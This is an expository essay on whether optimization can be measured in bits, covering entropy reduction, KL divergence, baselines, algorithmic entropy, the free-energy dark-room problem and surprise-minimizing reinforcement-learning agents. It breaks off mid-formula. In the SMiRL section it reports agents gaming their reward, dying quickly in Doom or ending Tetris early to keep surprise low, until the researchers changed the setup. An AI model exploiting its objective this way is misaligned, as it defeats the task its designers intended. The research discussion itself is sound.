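# Entropy reduction and steering toward preferred outcomes as measures of optimization

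## What would it mean to measure optimization in bits?

In information theory and the theory of agency, optimization is, roughly, the movement of a system from many possible states into a few. A ball dropped anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom. A building crew can start from countless arrangements of lumber and finish the same house, even if somebody moves the materials overnight. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. A computer program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction also fits this definition, because it still arrives at 1.41421 if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through. *Optimization*, a wiki page from the agent foundations research group Dovetail,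 describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space, but adds that the field has no agreed definition, formal or intuitive.

If optimization takes a system from many states to few, we can try to measure it by comparing the two numbers. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, compares space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater with a rocket that carries soil samples back to Earth. Both count as optimization, and the rocket plainly does more of it, but saying how much more requires a scale. The motive is partly practical, since Altair and Dovetail both regard AI as an optimization process whose nature will shape the future, and want to understand such processes before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, concedes that exact values cannot be calculated for most real problems and wants the number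 as an ideal against which to judge cruder methods.

Measuring optimization in bits is modeled on information theory. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) notes that "information" was a vague word until Claude Shannon gave it a unit, the bit, that applies equally to telegrams and television, and suggests that perhaps "optimization" can be made precise in the same way. Shannon achieved that generality by leaving out meaning. Messages usually mean something, but he wrote in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." The engineer needs to know only which messages are possible and how probable each one is.

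A theory of optimization that fully followed Shannon's approach would ignore what the optimization is for, and it is not obvious that anything worth measuring would remain. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026), a recent attempt to follow that approach, discards morality, market price and human preference, but it still defines value only relative to an agent's goal, as the rate at which the agent converts a scarce resource into progress toward that goal.

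### Eight boxes and three machines

Suppose a ball lies in one of eight numbered boxes, and nobody knows which. The state distribution p gives the probability of each possible state at a given time. Here the states are the boxes, and p(x) = 1/8 for every box x.

Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits of information. *What is Entropy* (Baez, 2024) uses the example of three fair coins. The sequence "heads, tails, heads" has probability 1/8, so learning that it came up gives 3 bits. The logarithm makes information add when probabilities multiply. Rarer events carry more information. Shannon puts the frequency of the letter E in English at 0.12 and of W at 0.02, so an E carries about 3.1 bits and a W about 5.6.

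Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the states:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the ball, each of the eight boxes contributes 1/8 × 3, and the total is 3 bits. Altair (2022), in *Introduction to abstract entropy*, explains this figure through yes-or-no questions. Asking whether the ball is in boxes 1 to 4 leaves four boxes, asking whether it is in the lower-numbered half of those leaves two, and a third question of the same kind finds it. For a given number of states, entropy is lower when they are not equally likely. A switch that is on in 99 cases out of 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because an observer can nearly always guess its position. Shannon showed that entropy is zero only when the outcome is certain, and that for n states it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all are equally likely.

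Shannon required the measure to vary continuously with the probabilities, to grow with the number of equally likely options, and to come out the same whether a choice is made all at once or in stages. For example, picking one half of a set of eight boxes and then one of the four boxes in that half should give 1 bit plus 2 bits, the same 3 bits as picking one of the eight directly. Only the formula above meets all three requirements, up to the choice of unit, although Shannon thought its real justification was its usefulness.

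Entropy reduction is entropy before a process acts minus entropy after it:

ΔH = H(before) − H(after)

If we learn only that the ball is in one of the first four boxes, entropy falls from 3 bits to 2, a reduction of 1 bit. This is the most direct way to quantify "from many states into few". In a footnote to *Introduction to abstract entropy*, Altair gives a decrease in entropy as the quickest description of optimization, but warns that the phrase hides "innumerable subtleties".

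Now let three machines loose on the boxes, each in a separate trial that starts with the ball equally likely to be anywhere.

- Machine A always leaves the ball in box 1.
- Machine B always leaves it in box 8.
- Machine C leaves it in box 1 or box 2, with equal chance.

The owner of the boxes ranks them from box 1, the best, to box 8, the worst. Any proposed measure of optimization must assign each machine a score, and we can fairly ask whether the scores make sense to the owner.

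### Comparing one distribution with another

Entropy describes a single distribution. Several proposals instead use tools from coding theory to compare two distributions, one for how the system ends up and one for how someone would like it to end up.

An efficient code gives short labels to common states and long labels to rare ones, as Morse code gives E a single dot. The best possible code for a distribution q spends −log₂ q(x) bits on state x. Take four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code for them uses labels of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Now suppose the sender was mistaken, and all four letters in fact turn up equally often. The average label then costs (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. This is the cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe samples from p with a code made for q:

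H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

A code made for the true frequencies would have cost 2 bits per letter. The wasted quarter of a bit is the KL divergence, which takes its initials from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

D(p||q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (*Entropy in Science of Science*, 2025). Its value can change when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a true distance. Let p be a coin that always lands heads and q a fair coin. Then D(p||q) is 1 bit, because a code designed for the fair coin uses one bit to report each toss of p, while a code designed for p needs none. D(q||p) is infinite, because a code designed for p has no codeword for tails.

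These quantities relate to goals when q represents what somebody wants, in which case q is called a target distribution. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) treats optimization as reducing the number of bits needed to describe the world in a code based on such a distribution.

### Preferences and baselines

The simplest way to write down what somebody wants is a goal set, a list of the outcomes that count as success. All other outcomes count as failure. The goal set for the rocket contains every state in which the samples are safely back on Earth.

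A preference ranking gives more information because it orders the outcomes from best to worst, though it doesn't measure how much better one is than another. We write x ≽ y when x is at least as good as y. The ranking must cover every pair of outcomes, and if x beats y and y beats z, then x must beat z. Ties are allowed. For someone who wants as many heads as possible from three coins, the eight possible results fall into four tiers: three heads (one result), two heads (three results), one head (three results) and no heads (one result). The owner of the boxes has a ranking without ties, 1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ 8. A ranking doesn't have to describe what a mind wants. Altair ranks the states of the crater by depth, although no one supposes that the probes care about depth.

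A ranking of states is enough to tell whether a system has moved up or down. Dovetail's companion page *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that comparing how strongly two systems have climbed requires more structure, such as a probability for each state. Yudkowsky's measure combines a ranking with probabilities to calculate how improbable it is to do at least this well by chance.

A ranking also gives no guidance on most gambles. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* supplies a case. Five outcomes run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and the choice lies between a 30 per cent chance of B with a 70 per cent chance of D, and a 40 per cent chance of A with a 60 per cent chance of E. To decide, one must say how much better E is than D. A utility function does this by giving each outcome x a number u(x) and ranking gambles by their expected value:

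E[u] = Σ p(x) u(x)

If outcomes A to E have utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both gambles have an expected utility of 3.4. If E's utility is 6 instead, the second gamble is better, at 4.0 to 3.4, though the ranking of the five outcomes has not changed. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding 100 to all of them, or doubling them, leaves every choice between gambles the same. This makes it hard to convert utilities into bits, because a bit has a fixed size.

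The last requirement is a baseline distribution for comparison, p₀, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the process under study were absent or did nothing. Another comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. The robot's builder is almost sure that the room would stay untidy without it, so the builder gives a tidy room a baseline probability of 1/2048. A tidy room then scores −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits.

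Commenters argued at some length over whether that 11 is a fact about the robot or about the builder's expectations. One replied that an experiment can replace imagining the outcome, by setting up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and recording what happens. Even so, somebody has to choose the comparison. For example, probes gathering in a few spots will astonish an observer who expects flat ground under the fog, but not one who has a map of the craters. Altair accepts that there is not always a clear, objective way to choose.

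The baseline is easy to choose in the box example. If no machine acts, the ball stays where it is, so p₀(x) = 1/8 for every box, the same as the starting distribution. The two distributions would differ if the shelf were tilted so that the ball rolled into box 8 on its own. The starting distribution would still have 3 bits of entropy, but the baseline would put all its probability on box 8.

### Scoring a known goal and revealing an unknown one

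People want a measure of optimization for two purposes, and do not always say which. One is to score a process against a goal they already know. For example, the owner of the boxes states the ranking, someone runs a machine many times, and the measure turns the ranking and results into a number. The other is to detect from behaviour alone that a process has a goal, and to identify that goal. For example, a visitor who has never met the owner sees machine B put the ball in box 8 every morning and wonders whether B has a purpose.

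Scoring optimization requires a goal as an input. Altair calls this criterion an "input parameter" and declines to rule any criterion out. Yudkowsky likewise starts his calculation by assuming a preference ordering and some way of measuring the space of outcomes.

Inferring a system's preferences from its behaviour is harder, because any behaviour fits some goal. If a coin is tossed 30 times, the exact sequence that results had a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted that sequence would have hit a very small target. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that no mind wanted it. He answers that positing a goal is justified only if stating what the supposed mind wants, and how capable it is, shortens the description of later events by more than the statement adds. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts the tosses just as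 well without mentioning wants. Altair notes the same difficulty, since one can take whatever path a system followed, declare that path to be the preference ordering, and call the system a strong optimizer.

Some measures can serve either purpose, depending on what the investigator supplies. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one that works with either a single known utility function or a class of candidates.

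Much of the dispute over entropy comes from writers having different purposes in mind. The owner of the boxes already has a goal, so they can easily use a measure that requires one, and they have good reason to object to a measure that leaves it out. The visitor has no ranking of outcomes to supply, so a measure that requires a goal seems useless to them. Entropy reduction appeals to the visitor because it can be calculated from just the state distribution before and after.

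## Why does a fall in entropy say nothing about direction?

Machine A always leaves the ball in box 1 and machine B always leaves it in box 8, so both remove all 3 bits of the ball's entropy. Machine C leaves the ball in box 1 or box 2 with equal probability, so 1 bit remains and it removes only 2. The owner would rank the machines A, C, B, but entropy reduction ranks B equal to A and above C.

The same thing happens with any number of boxes and any machine, because relabelling the states never changes their entropy. Let σ be a rule that gives each box a new number, with no two boxes getting the same one. If p(x) is the probability of box x, write p′ for the distribution over the new numbers, so that p′(σ(x)) = p(x). Then

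H(p′) = −Σ p′(σ(x)) log₂ p′(σ(x)) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = H(p)

Both sums contain the same eight terms, possibly in a different order. Renumbering the boxes from the other end, so that 1 becomes 8, 2 becomes 7 and so on, reverses the owner's ranking without changing any machine's score. A machine that reliably achieves something therefore scores the same as one that reliably achieves the reverse. For example, a machine that splits its results evenly between two boxes scores 2 bits for any of the 28 possible pairs, including boxes 7 and 8.

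Entropy can fall by the same amount whether or not the outcome is wanted, even though people often describe low entropy as order, which makes it sound desirable. *Introduction to abstract entropy* gives the example of a Rubik's Cube, which takes about 65 bits to specify when all positions are equally likely. A robot that always solves the cube lowers its entropy by about 65 bits, as does a robot that always leaves it in one particular scrambled position. Altair also describes a labelling in which the solved cube has the lowest entropy because it gets the shortest label, and other positions get longer labels the more moves they are from solved. With those labels, falling entropy does mean progress toward a solution, but only because somebody who cares about solving cubes chose them. Altair grants that the labels could be assigned at random, and says that what makes ordered states special has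 "nothing to do with this abstract entropy."

### Movement away from uniform

KL divergence gives a more exact account of what entropy reduction does measure. Let u be the uniform distribution over n states, so that u(x) = 1/n. Then

D(p||u) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / (1/n)] = log₂ n + Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = log₂ n − H(p)

and rearranging gives

H(p) = log₂ n − D(p||u)

Entropy is the largest value it could have, minus the divergence from uniform. When we subtract the entropy after a process from the entropy before it, the two log₂ n terms cancel:

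ΔH = D(after||u) − D(before||u)

So entropy reduction measures how much further from uniform the system has moved. The ball's starting distribution is uniform, so the last term is zero and each machine's score is the divergence of its results from uniform. For A and B that is log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits, and for C it is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits. The score doesn't show the direction of the move, just as knowing that a hiker is 3 kilometres from the car park doesn't show which direction the hiker is in. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also moves away from uniform, even though nobody controls it.

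If the starting distribution is not uniform, a machine can produce the best outcome for its owner every time and still score zero. Suppose the ball always starts in box 8 and a fourth machine always carries it to box 1, the owner's favorite. The ball's position is certain both before and after, so entropy is zero throughout.

### Success that raises entropy

Some goals require entropy to go up. For example, a dealer shuffles a new deck of cards, whose order everyone knows. The deck can be in any of 52! orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a perfectly shuffled deck has log₂(52!) ≈ 225.6 bits of entropy. Trefethen and Trefethen (1998), in *How many shuffles to randomize a deck of cards?*, calculated how much information about the original order remains after each riffle shuffle. They define information as log₂(52!) minus entropy, which is again the divergence from the uniform distribution.

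| Riffle shuffles | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 225.58 |
| 1 | 173.58 |
| 2 | 121.58 |
| 3 | 69.87 |
| 4 | 27.27 |
| 5 | 7.95 |
| 6 | 2.07 |
| 7 | 0.52 |

The early shuffles each destroy about 52 bits of information about the deck's order, one per card. Later shuffles each remove about three quarters of the information left. A dealer who stops after seven shuffles has raised the deck's entropy by about 225.1 bits, which is an entropy reduction of −225.1 bits. A cardsharp who secretly puts a fairly shuffled deck into a prearranged order achieves an entropy reduction of +225.6 bits.

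We could reverse the sign for dealers, but only if we already know that a dealer wants a random deck. Even then, the number of bits may not measure what the players care about. The popular advice to shuffle seven times is based instead on total variation distance, which measures how much a perfectly skilled gambler could expect to win from a house that treats the deck as random. After four shuffles, about 88 per cent of the information is gone, but the gambler's advantage has barely fallen. Trefethen and Trefethen suggest that the game determines which measure matters more to card players.

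Sonata Green, a commenter on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, raises a similar case. Someone who keeps pigeons wants a wall with as many cubby-holes as possible. There are more ways to arrange n + 1 holes than n, so each improvement increases the number of states the wall might be in. Wentworth responds by using a code that gives smooth walls even longer descriptions than walls full of holes. This replaces entropy with cross-entropy, which requires someone to supply a target distribution.

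### How much should an easy goal score?

Another commenter, localdeity, concedes that satisfying a preference always shrinks the set of possible states, but objects that the shrinkage can be arbitrarily small and need not be proportional to the gain in utility. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the world, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Someone hates 2⁹⁸ of them, picked at random, and is equally happy with the rest. The states they are happy with make up three quarters of the total, and specifying one of them takes about 99.58 bits. Moving from complete uncertainty to a guarantee of happiness therefore lowers entropy by only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

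Wentworth calls this "a feature, not a bug." This person is easy to please, so pleasing them should count as little optimization. Pleasing them also leaves other agents nearly all their options, which matters when they make deals. And because utility, unlike the bit, has no fixed unit, calling a gain in utility large or small means little without another gain to compare it with.

Localdeity answers that differences within one utility function can still be meaningful. Suppose half the happy states are worth 1 and the other half 2. The hated states could be worth 0, −100 or −10¹⁰⁰, and each value gives a different set of preferences. Escaping the hated quarter matters far more in the last case, but entropy falls by 0.42 bits in all three.

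Wentworth's defence works if the number is meant to measure how hard a target is to hit by luck, since a world chosen at random would satisfy this person three times out of four. But a plain fall in entropy does not measure even that. A process that always lands the world somewhere in the hated quarter leaves 98 bits of entropy and so scores 2 bits, nearly five times the score for giving the person what they want. Wentworth's measure avoids this result because it counts bits in a code built around the preferred states.

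Bits also don't measure effort. Localdeity points out that anyone can type 100 digits of their own choosing, which selects one sequence out of 10¹⁰⁰, or about 332 bits. Raising one's fortune to a trillion dollars is harder, but it selects one whole-dollar amount out of about 10¹², or about 40 bits. Localdeity also imagines ten heavy rocks and a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. One person wants the rocks along the bottom row, another wants them in the left-hand column, and a third wants them along the top row. If the rocks are interchangeable, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to place them, so each person wants the same fall in entropy, about 44 bits. But if the rocks start level with the bottom row, filling that row needs no lifting, while the column needs 45 lifts of one rock by one row and the top row needs 90.

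Wentworth replies that we care about the lifting only because energy is scarce and has other uses. Energy used on the top row could have made some other part of the world easier to describe, so a fair account would include the rest of the world and count that lost opportunity against the top row. Localdeity applies the thermodynamics literally to a charged battery, which has few possible states. Once somebody uses the charge, it becomes waste heat, which has many. A person who drains the battery to have a robot turn a huge stone die to a chosen face therefore ends up with more possible states overall than a person who leaves the battery alone. The same energy might instead turn 1,000 small dice to chosen faces. If only the upper faces count, that produces about 2,585 bits of order, compared with 2.6 for the huge die.

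I think localdeity has the better of this part of the argument. 

### Choosing a coordinate

Measuring entropy reduction requires choices beyond the two distributions, but these are easy to miss when the boxes are already defined. The measure appealed to the visitor because it seemed to need only the distributions.

Consider a position x that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a continuous quantity with probability density f, the usual counterpart of entropy is −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx. If x is uniform over an interval of width w, this comes to log₂ w. A process that takes x from uniform on [0, 1] to uniform on [1/2, 1] lowers it from 0 to −1, a fall of 1 bit. (Unlike the entropy of a ball in a box, this quantity can be negative.)

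Now let a second observer record the same process as y = x². Changing coordinates adds the average of log₂ |dy/dx| to the entropy, and here dy/dx = 2x. Before the process, the average of log₂ 2x is 1 − 1/ln 2, or about −0.44. Afterwards it is 2 − 1/ln 2, or about 0.56. The second observer therefore finds

before: 0 − 0.44 = −0.44
after: −1 + 0.56 = −0.44

and reports no fall at all. Squaring squeezes small values of x together and spreads large ones apart. At the start, half the probability lies in the cramped stretch of y between 0 and 1/4. The process moves all of it into the roomier stretch between 1/4 and 1, and the extra room exactly offsets the gain in certainty about x. An observer who records x³ would find that entropy has risen by 1 bit.

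KL divergence from the starting distribution does not have this problem. The process doubles the density everywhere in the upper half of the interval, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 2 and the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Changing coordinates to y multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the divergence is still 1 bit. Divergence stays the same because it has an explicit reference distribution. Entropy on a continuous space also has a reference, but it is implicit and is uniform in whatever coordinate the observer used.

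### Choosing where the system ends

The relabelling proof applies to any closed physical system whose laws are deterministic and reversible. Each state leads to exactly one later state, and no two states lead to the same one, so one step of the laws relabels the states and leaves entropy unchanged. The same conclusion holds in classical mechanics, where states are continuous, because the motion preserves volumes in the space of positions and momenta (Liouville's theorem). *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023) puts this in terms of information, which physics neither creates nor destroys at the finest level of detail.

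Nobody can follow a gas at that level of detail, so physicists divide the space of states into cells and track which cell the gas is in. Movement between cells looks random. If the chance of moving to each cell depends only on the present cell, then entropy, suitably weighted for cell size, cannot fall on average. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists still don't know exactly which physical systems meet this condition, even approximately.

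Either way, the total entropy does not fall, apart from small chance fluctuations in the coarser description. Machine A moves the ball from any of eight possible positions to a single one, so the drop in the ball's entropy must be offset elsewhere. Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, lists three ways this can happen.

The machine can give off waste heat. Three bits correspond to about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy.

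A process that lowers the ball's entropy can also offset the fall by recording in memory which box the ball came from. Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper from nineteenth-century physics, does this with a gas. It opens a small door when a particle approaches from the left and closes it to particles from the right, until all the gas is on the right. A particle on the right may have started there or come through the door, and the gas alone no longer shows which. Under reversible laws the past must be recoverable from the present, so the demon's memory has to record where each particle started, and the memory's entropy rises by at least as much as the gas's falls.

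Finally, the machine can use information it already has. Suppose it starts with a note of the ball's box number. The ball and the note each have 3 bits of entropy, but together they also have only 3, because each determines the other. They share 3 bits of mutual information, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. The machine reads the note and carries the ball to box 1. The ball now has no entropy and the note still has 3 bits, so the total is unchanged, without anything having to warm up or any memory having to fill. Daniel C points out that the demon's work can likewise be split into copying information about the gas and then using the copy.

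Machine A's score depends on where we draw the boundary. The figures below give the fall in entropy, in bits, for each way of offsetting it.

| Payment | Ball alone | Ball and machine | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat | 3 | 3 | 0 at most |
| New memory | 3 | 0 at most | 0 at most |
| Existing note | 3 | 0 at most | 0 at most |

Drawing the boundary around the ball seems natural because we know the exercise is about the ball. In other cases, we also need some knowledge of the goal to decide where the boundary belongs. A refrigerator cools its shelves and warms the kitchen, and we judge it by the shelves because we want to keep the food there cold. Another commenter on Wentworth's post, tailcalled, describes a programmer who speeds up a slow algorithm on a busy server. The freed capacity immediately goes to a wide range of other tasks, so the contents of the server's memory become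 harder to predict. Wentworth answers that the program's running time is being compressed, with its output held constant. This answer is sensible, but it depends on knowing that the programmer wanted a faster program.

### Entropy without a distribution

Shannon entropy is a property of a probability distribution, which Daniel C finds awkward for physics. If an observer changes their mind about what is in the demon's memory, the entropy they assign to it changes, but the demon's ability to sort gas presumably does not. Ebtekar and Hutter give the example of a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. Averaging over the two cases suggests that the robot can do about half a charge of work, but it can do either a full charge's worth or none.

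They recommend algorithmic entropy, a quantity that the computer scientist Péter Gács defined for individual states:

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

Here x is a cell, π(x) is its volume in the underlying space of states, and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print a description of x. If all cells have the same volume, their algorithmic entropies differ only because of K(x). A gas with every particle in one place has low algorithmic entropy, because a short program can print the same coordinates over and over. A deck in an apparently random order also has low algorithmic entropy if a short program generates that order, whatever anyone believes about the deck.

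Daniel C proposes using this quantity in the theory of optimization. A demon that finds a pattern in the gas can compress its records and so needs less memory. A machine can likewise compress its waste heat before releasing it, provided it does so before the heat mixes with the surroundings. What an agent can do with its knowledge then depends on how much a description of the agent shortens a description of the system, not on anyone's opinion of how the two are correlated.

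This removes the observer's distribution, but somebody still has to choose the cells and the computer. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the choice of computer hardly matters. The values of K(x) on two computers differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Even a translator of 12 gibibytes, or about 100 billion bits, would shift entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for a large physical system. But for a ball in eight boxes, where the whole dispute is over 3 bits, the choice of computer could determine the answer. K(x) is also hard to use in practice, because no program can calculate it in general. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but nobody can prove a large lower bound for a particular x.

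Even if we could calculate algorithmic entropy exactly, we could not infer a direction from it. Let σ be a relabelling that one short program can carry out and another can undo, such as counting from the other end. To print σ(x), we can run the shortest program for x and then apply σ, so K(σ(x)) is at most K(x) plus a small constant. Undoing σ gives the reverse bound, so the two values differ by at most a small constant. If the cells are equal in size, a deck sorted from ace to king therefore has nearly the same algorithmic entropy as one sorted from king to ace, and so do an owner's best and worst boxes on a very long shelf.

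When two states do differ greatly, the one that is simpler to describe gets the lower score, but it need not be the one anybody wants. A blank hard disk has a very short description, while a disk that holds a photographer's life's work has a long one, even after the best possible compression. Wiping the photographer's disk therefore greatly reduces its algorithmic entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter define the shortfall from maximum entropy as a measure of how implausible it is that a state came from equilibrium, and a blank disk is very unlikely to arise by chance.

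Daniel C treats low entropy as a capacity to optimize, which seems the better way to interpret it. A demon with 100 bits of blank memory can use them to move gas into the left half of a room or the right half, and the blank memory has the same algorithmic entropy whichever half the demon is about to fill.

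## What do agents do when entropy is their objective?

Mathematically, a fall in entropy does not determine which outcomes an agent steers toward, but it would still be decent evidence of a goal if agents that only lower entropy usually ended up doing something useful. Researchers have debated hypothetical agents of this kind and built real ones, along with others that raise entropy.

### The dark room

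The free-energy principle, a theory of the brain associated mainly with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. The surprise of a sensation is its Shannon information, so long-run average surprise is entropy. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Critics object that an animal could best avoid surprise by finding a dark, silent room and never leaving. Its sensations there would never change, so their entropy would be zero. But real animals play and explore, and most would starve if they stayed in such a room.

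Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection in a conversation, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston answers that a dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, whereas his theory concerns H(s|m), the average surprise relative to a model m. The model includes the creature's body and inherited expectations as well as what it has learned. In the terms used here, H(s|m) is a cross-entropy, because the sensations follow one distribution and the expectations another.

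Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1/1024 and divides the rest equally among eight daylight scenes. In a dark room, its surprise is 10 bits at every moment, although the entropy of its sensations is zero. In a meadow where the eight scenes appear equally often, the entropy is 3 bits and the average surprise is about 3 bits. To minimize surprise, the creature should leave the room, even though leaving raises the entropy of its sensations. A cave animal that expects darkness should stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

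This answers the objection by adding a target, the distribution m, which determines that one creature goes into the meadow and the other stays in its cave. Later defenders of the theory are fairly open about this. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* attributes the solution to prior preferences, since humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms, though a bat might. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an inborn aversion to dehydration as an example of the beliefs that define surprise. Active inference, the part of the theory that deals with action, uses a single distribution for both what an agent prefers and what it expects.

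Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, thinks the reply is too permissive, because if a creature's model can be anything, any behaviour reduces surprise under some model. He imagines four robot cameras in a football stadium, which all minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. A patch of pink appears. The first camera models how light falls on solid objects, assigns pink a fairly low probability, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second models pictures as made of blobs and does nothing. The third assigns high probability to checkered textures and moves away until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has a model of football, identifies the patch as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

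Friston replies that evolution, or the cameras' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy. But a designer who wants good footage already has a goal. Clark, the philosopher, adds that selection compares models only within some niche and over some period, and Friston and colleagues never agree on whether the theory specifies the niche and period. Clark seems right to raise this, because many species live in the same wood and it is hard to say what would make one of them the optimal inhabitant.

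### Surprise minimization in games

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that mostly start without the inherited expectations on which Friston's reply depends. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, which normally measures success at some task. Here the reward for reaching state s is

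r(s) = log p(s)

where p is a distribution fitted to the states that the agent has already met in the current episode. In the falling-block game Tetris, p records how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been empty 90 per cent of the time, finding it empty costs the agent about 0.15 bits and finding it full costs about 3.3. The total cost over an episode is, on average, an upper bound on the summed entropy of the agent's states, so earning more reward pushes that bound down. The agent also sees p itself, which lets it accept some surprise now in order to make later states more familiar.

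After 3,000 rounds of training on a small Tetris board, the surprise-minimizing agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost games. It did as well as an agent rewarded directly for not losing. In the shooting game Doom, surprise-minimizing agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and another learned to stay on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. Agents rewarded for novelty instead built ever more varied heaps of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff.

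Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they are unstable: trouble arrives whether or not the agent does anything. To check this, they estimated the entropy that different agents produced in several games. The figures below are comparable within a row but not between rows. (The Doom figure can be negative because the states there are continuous.)

| Game | Random actions | Novelty seeker | Surprise minimizer |
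|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Gravitar | 167.8 | 198.6 | 141.3 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |

In Tetris, random play produces almost as much entropy as the novelty seeker does, and an agent needs skill to reduce it. In Berzerk, random play produces nearly as little entropy as the surprise minimizer does, so an agent has little to learn from reducing it. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected their method to do badly on most Atari games.

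Even in the unstable games, the agents found dark rooms. In Doom they died as fast as possible, because each death returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to switch on "god mode", which stops the agent from dying. In Tetris, an agent could keep entropy low by quickly stacking its pieces in one tower and ending the game, so the researchers made the episode continue after a loss, with a fresh board but the same record of past states. Neither change directly rewards Tetris scores or dodging fireballs, but the researchers made both because they didn't want agents that lost quickly. The humanoid results depended less on such choices, since the agents still learned to avoid falls in the cliff and pedestal tasks when every episode had a fixed length.

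The researchers could also choose the target. Before a game of Tetris, they put a picture of a desired board into the agent's record, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble it. The same algorithm produced a solid box or a checkerboard, depending on the picture. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) later added the surprise reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to an ordinary reward for setting energy prices. Energy use became steadier, but the ordinary reward still defined the task.

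### Letting the agent choose the sign

A surprise minimizer in a quiet maze stands still. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this and then tried to repair it with an agent that can either lower or raise entropy. Before each episode, a trial-and-error rule decides whether the agent will earn reward for low surprise or for high surprise. Afterwards the rule receives the score

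f = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

where H(random) is the entropy that results from random actions. If that is 100, an agent that brings entropy down to 60 and one that drives it up to 140 both score 0.4. The reasoning is that a random agent cannot respond to what it sees, so a large gap in either direction is a sign of control.

The rule often led the agent to a suitable objective. The agent learned to raise entropy in the maze, where it reached the goal, and to lower entropy in Tetris, where it survived. In another game, the player scores by catching butterflies that flutter at random around a field. Each catch removes a source of randomness, so a pure surprise minimizer catches butterflies and a pure maximizer avoids them. In a large field, the adaptive agent learned to lower entropy and caught more than half of them.

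Hugessen and colleagues then changed the number of butterflies in the field. When there were very few, random movement rarely caught one, so the agent could make a bigger difference by lowering entropy, and it caught nearly all of them. When the field was crowded, random movement already caught many, so the agent could make a bigger difference by raising entropy. It learned to avoid the butterflies and got a low score. The task and the agent's objective were the same in both cases. The formula takes an absolute value, so it measures how much control the agent has over entropy but not whether the agent raises or lowers it.

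In Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the game's own score ended up with about the same entropy as random agents, so neither high nor low entropy was a sign of skill.

These games suggest that entropy falls with success when failure is more varied than success, as with a tumbling humanoid or a field of uncaught butterflies. When failure is monotonous, as for an agent that never moves through its maze, entropy tends to rise with success. We can tell which case applies only if we already know what counts as failure.

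### Agents that maximize entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that the goal of behaviour is to keep as many futures open as possible. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent in state s₀ maximizes

V(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

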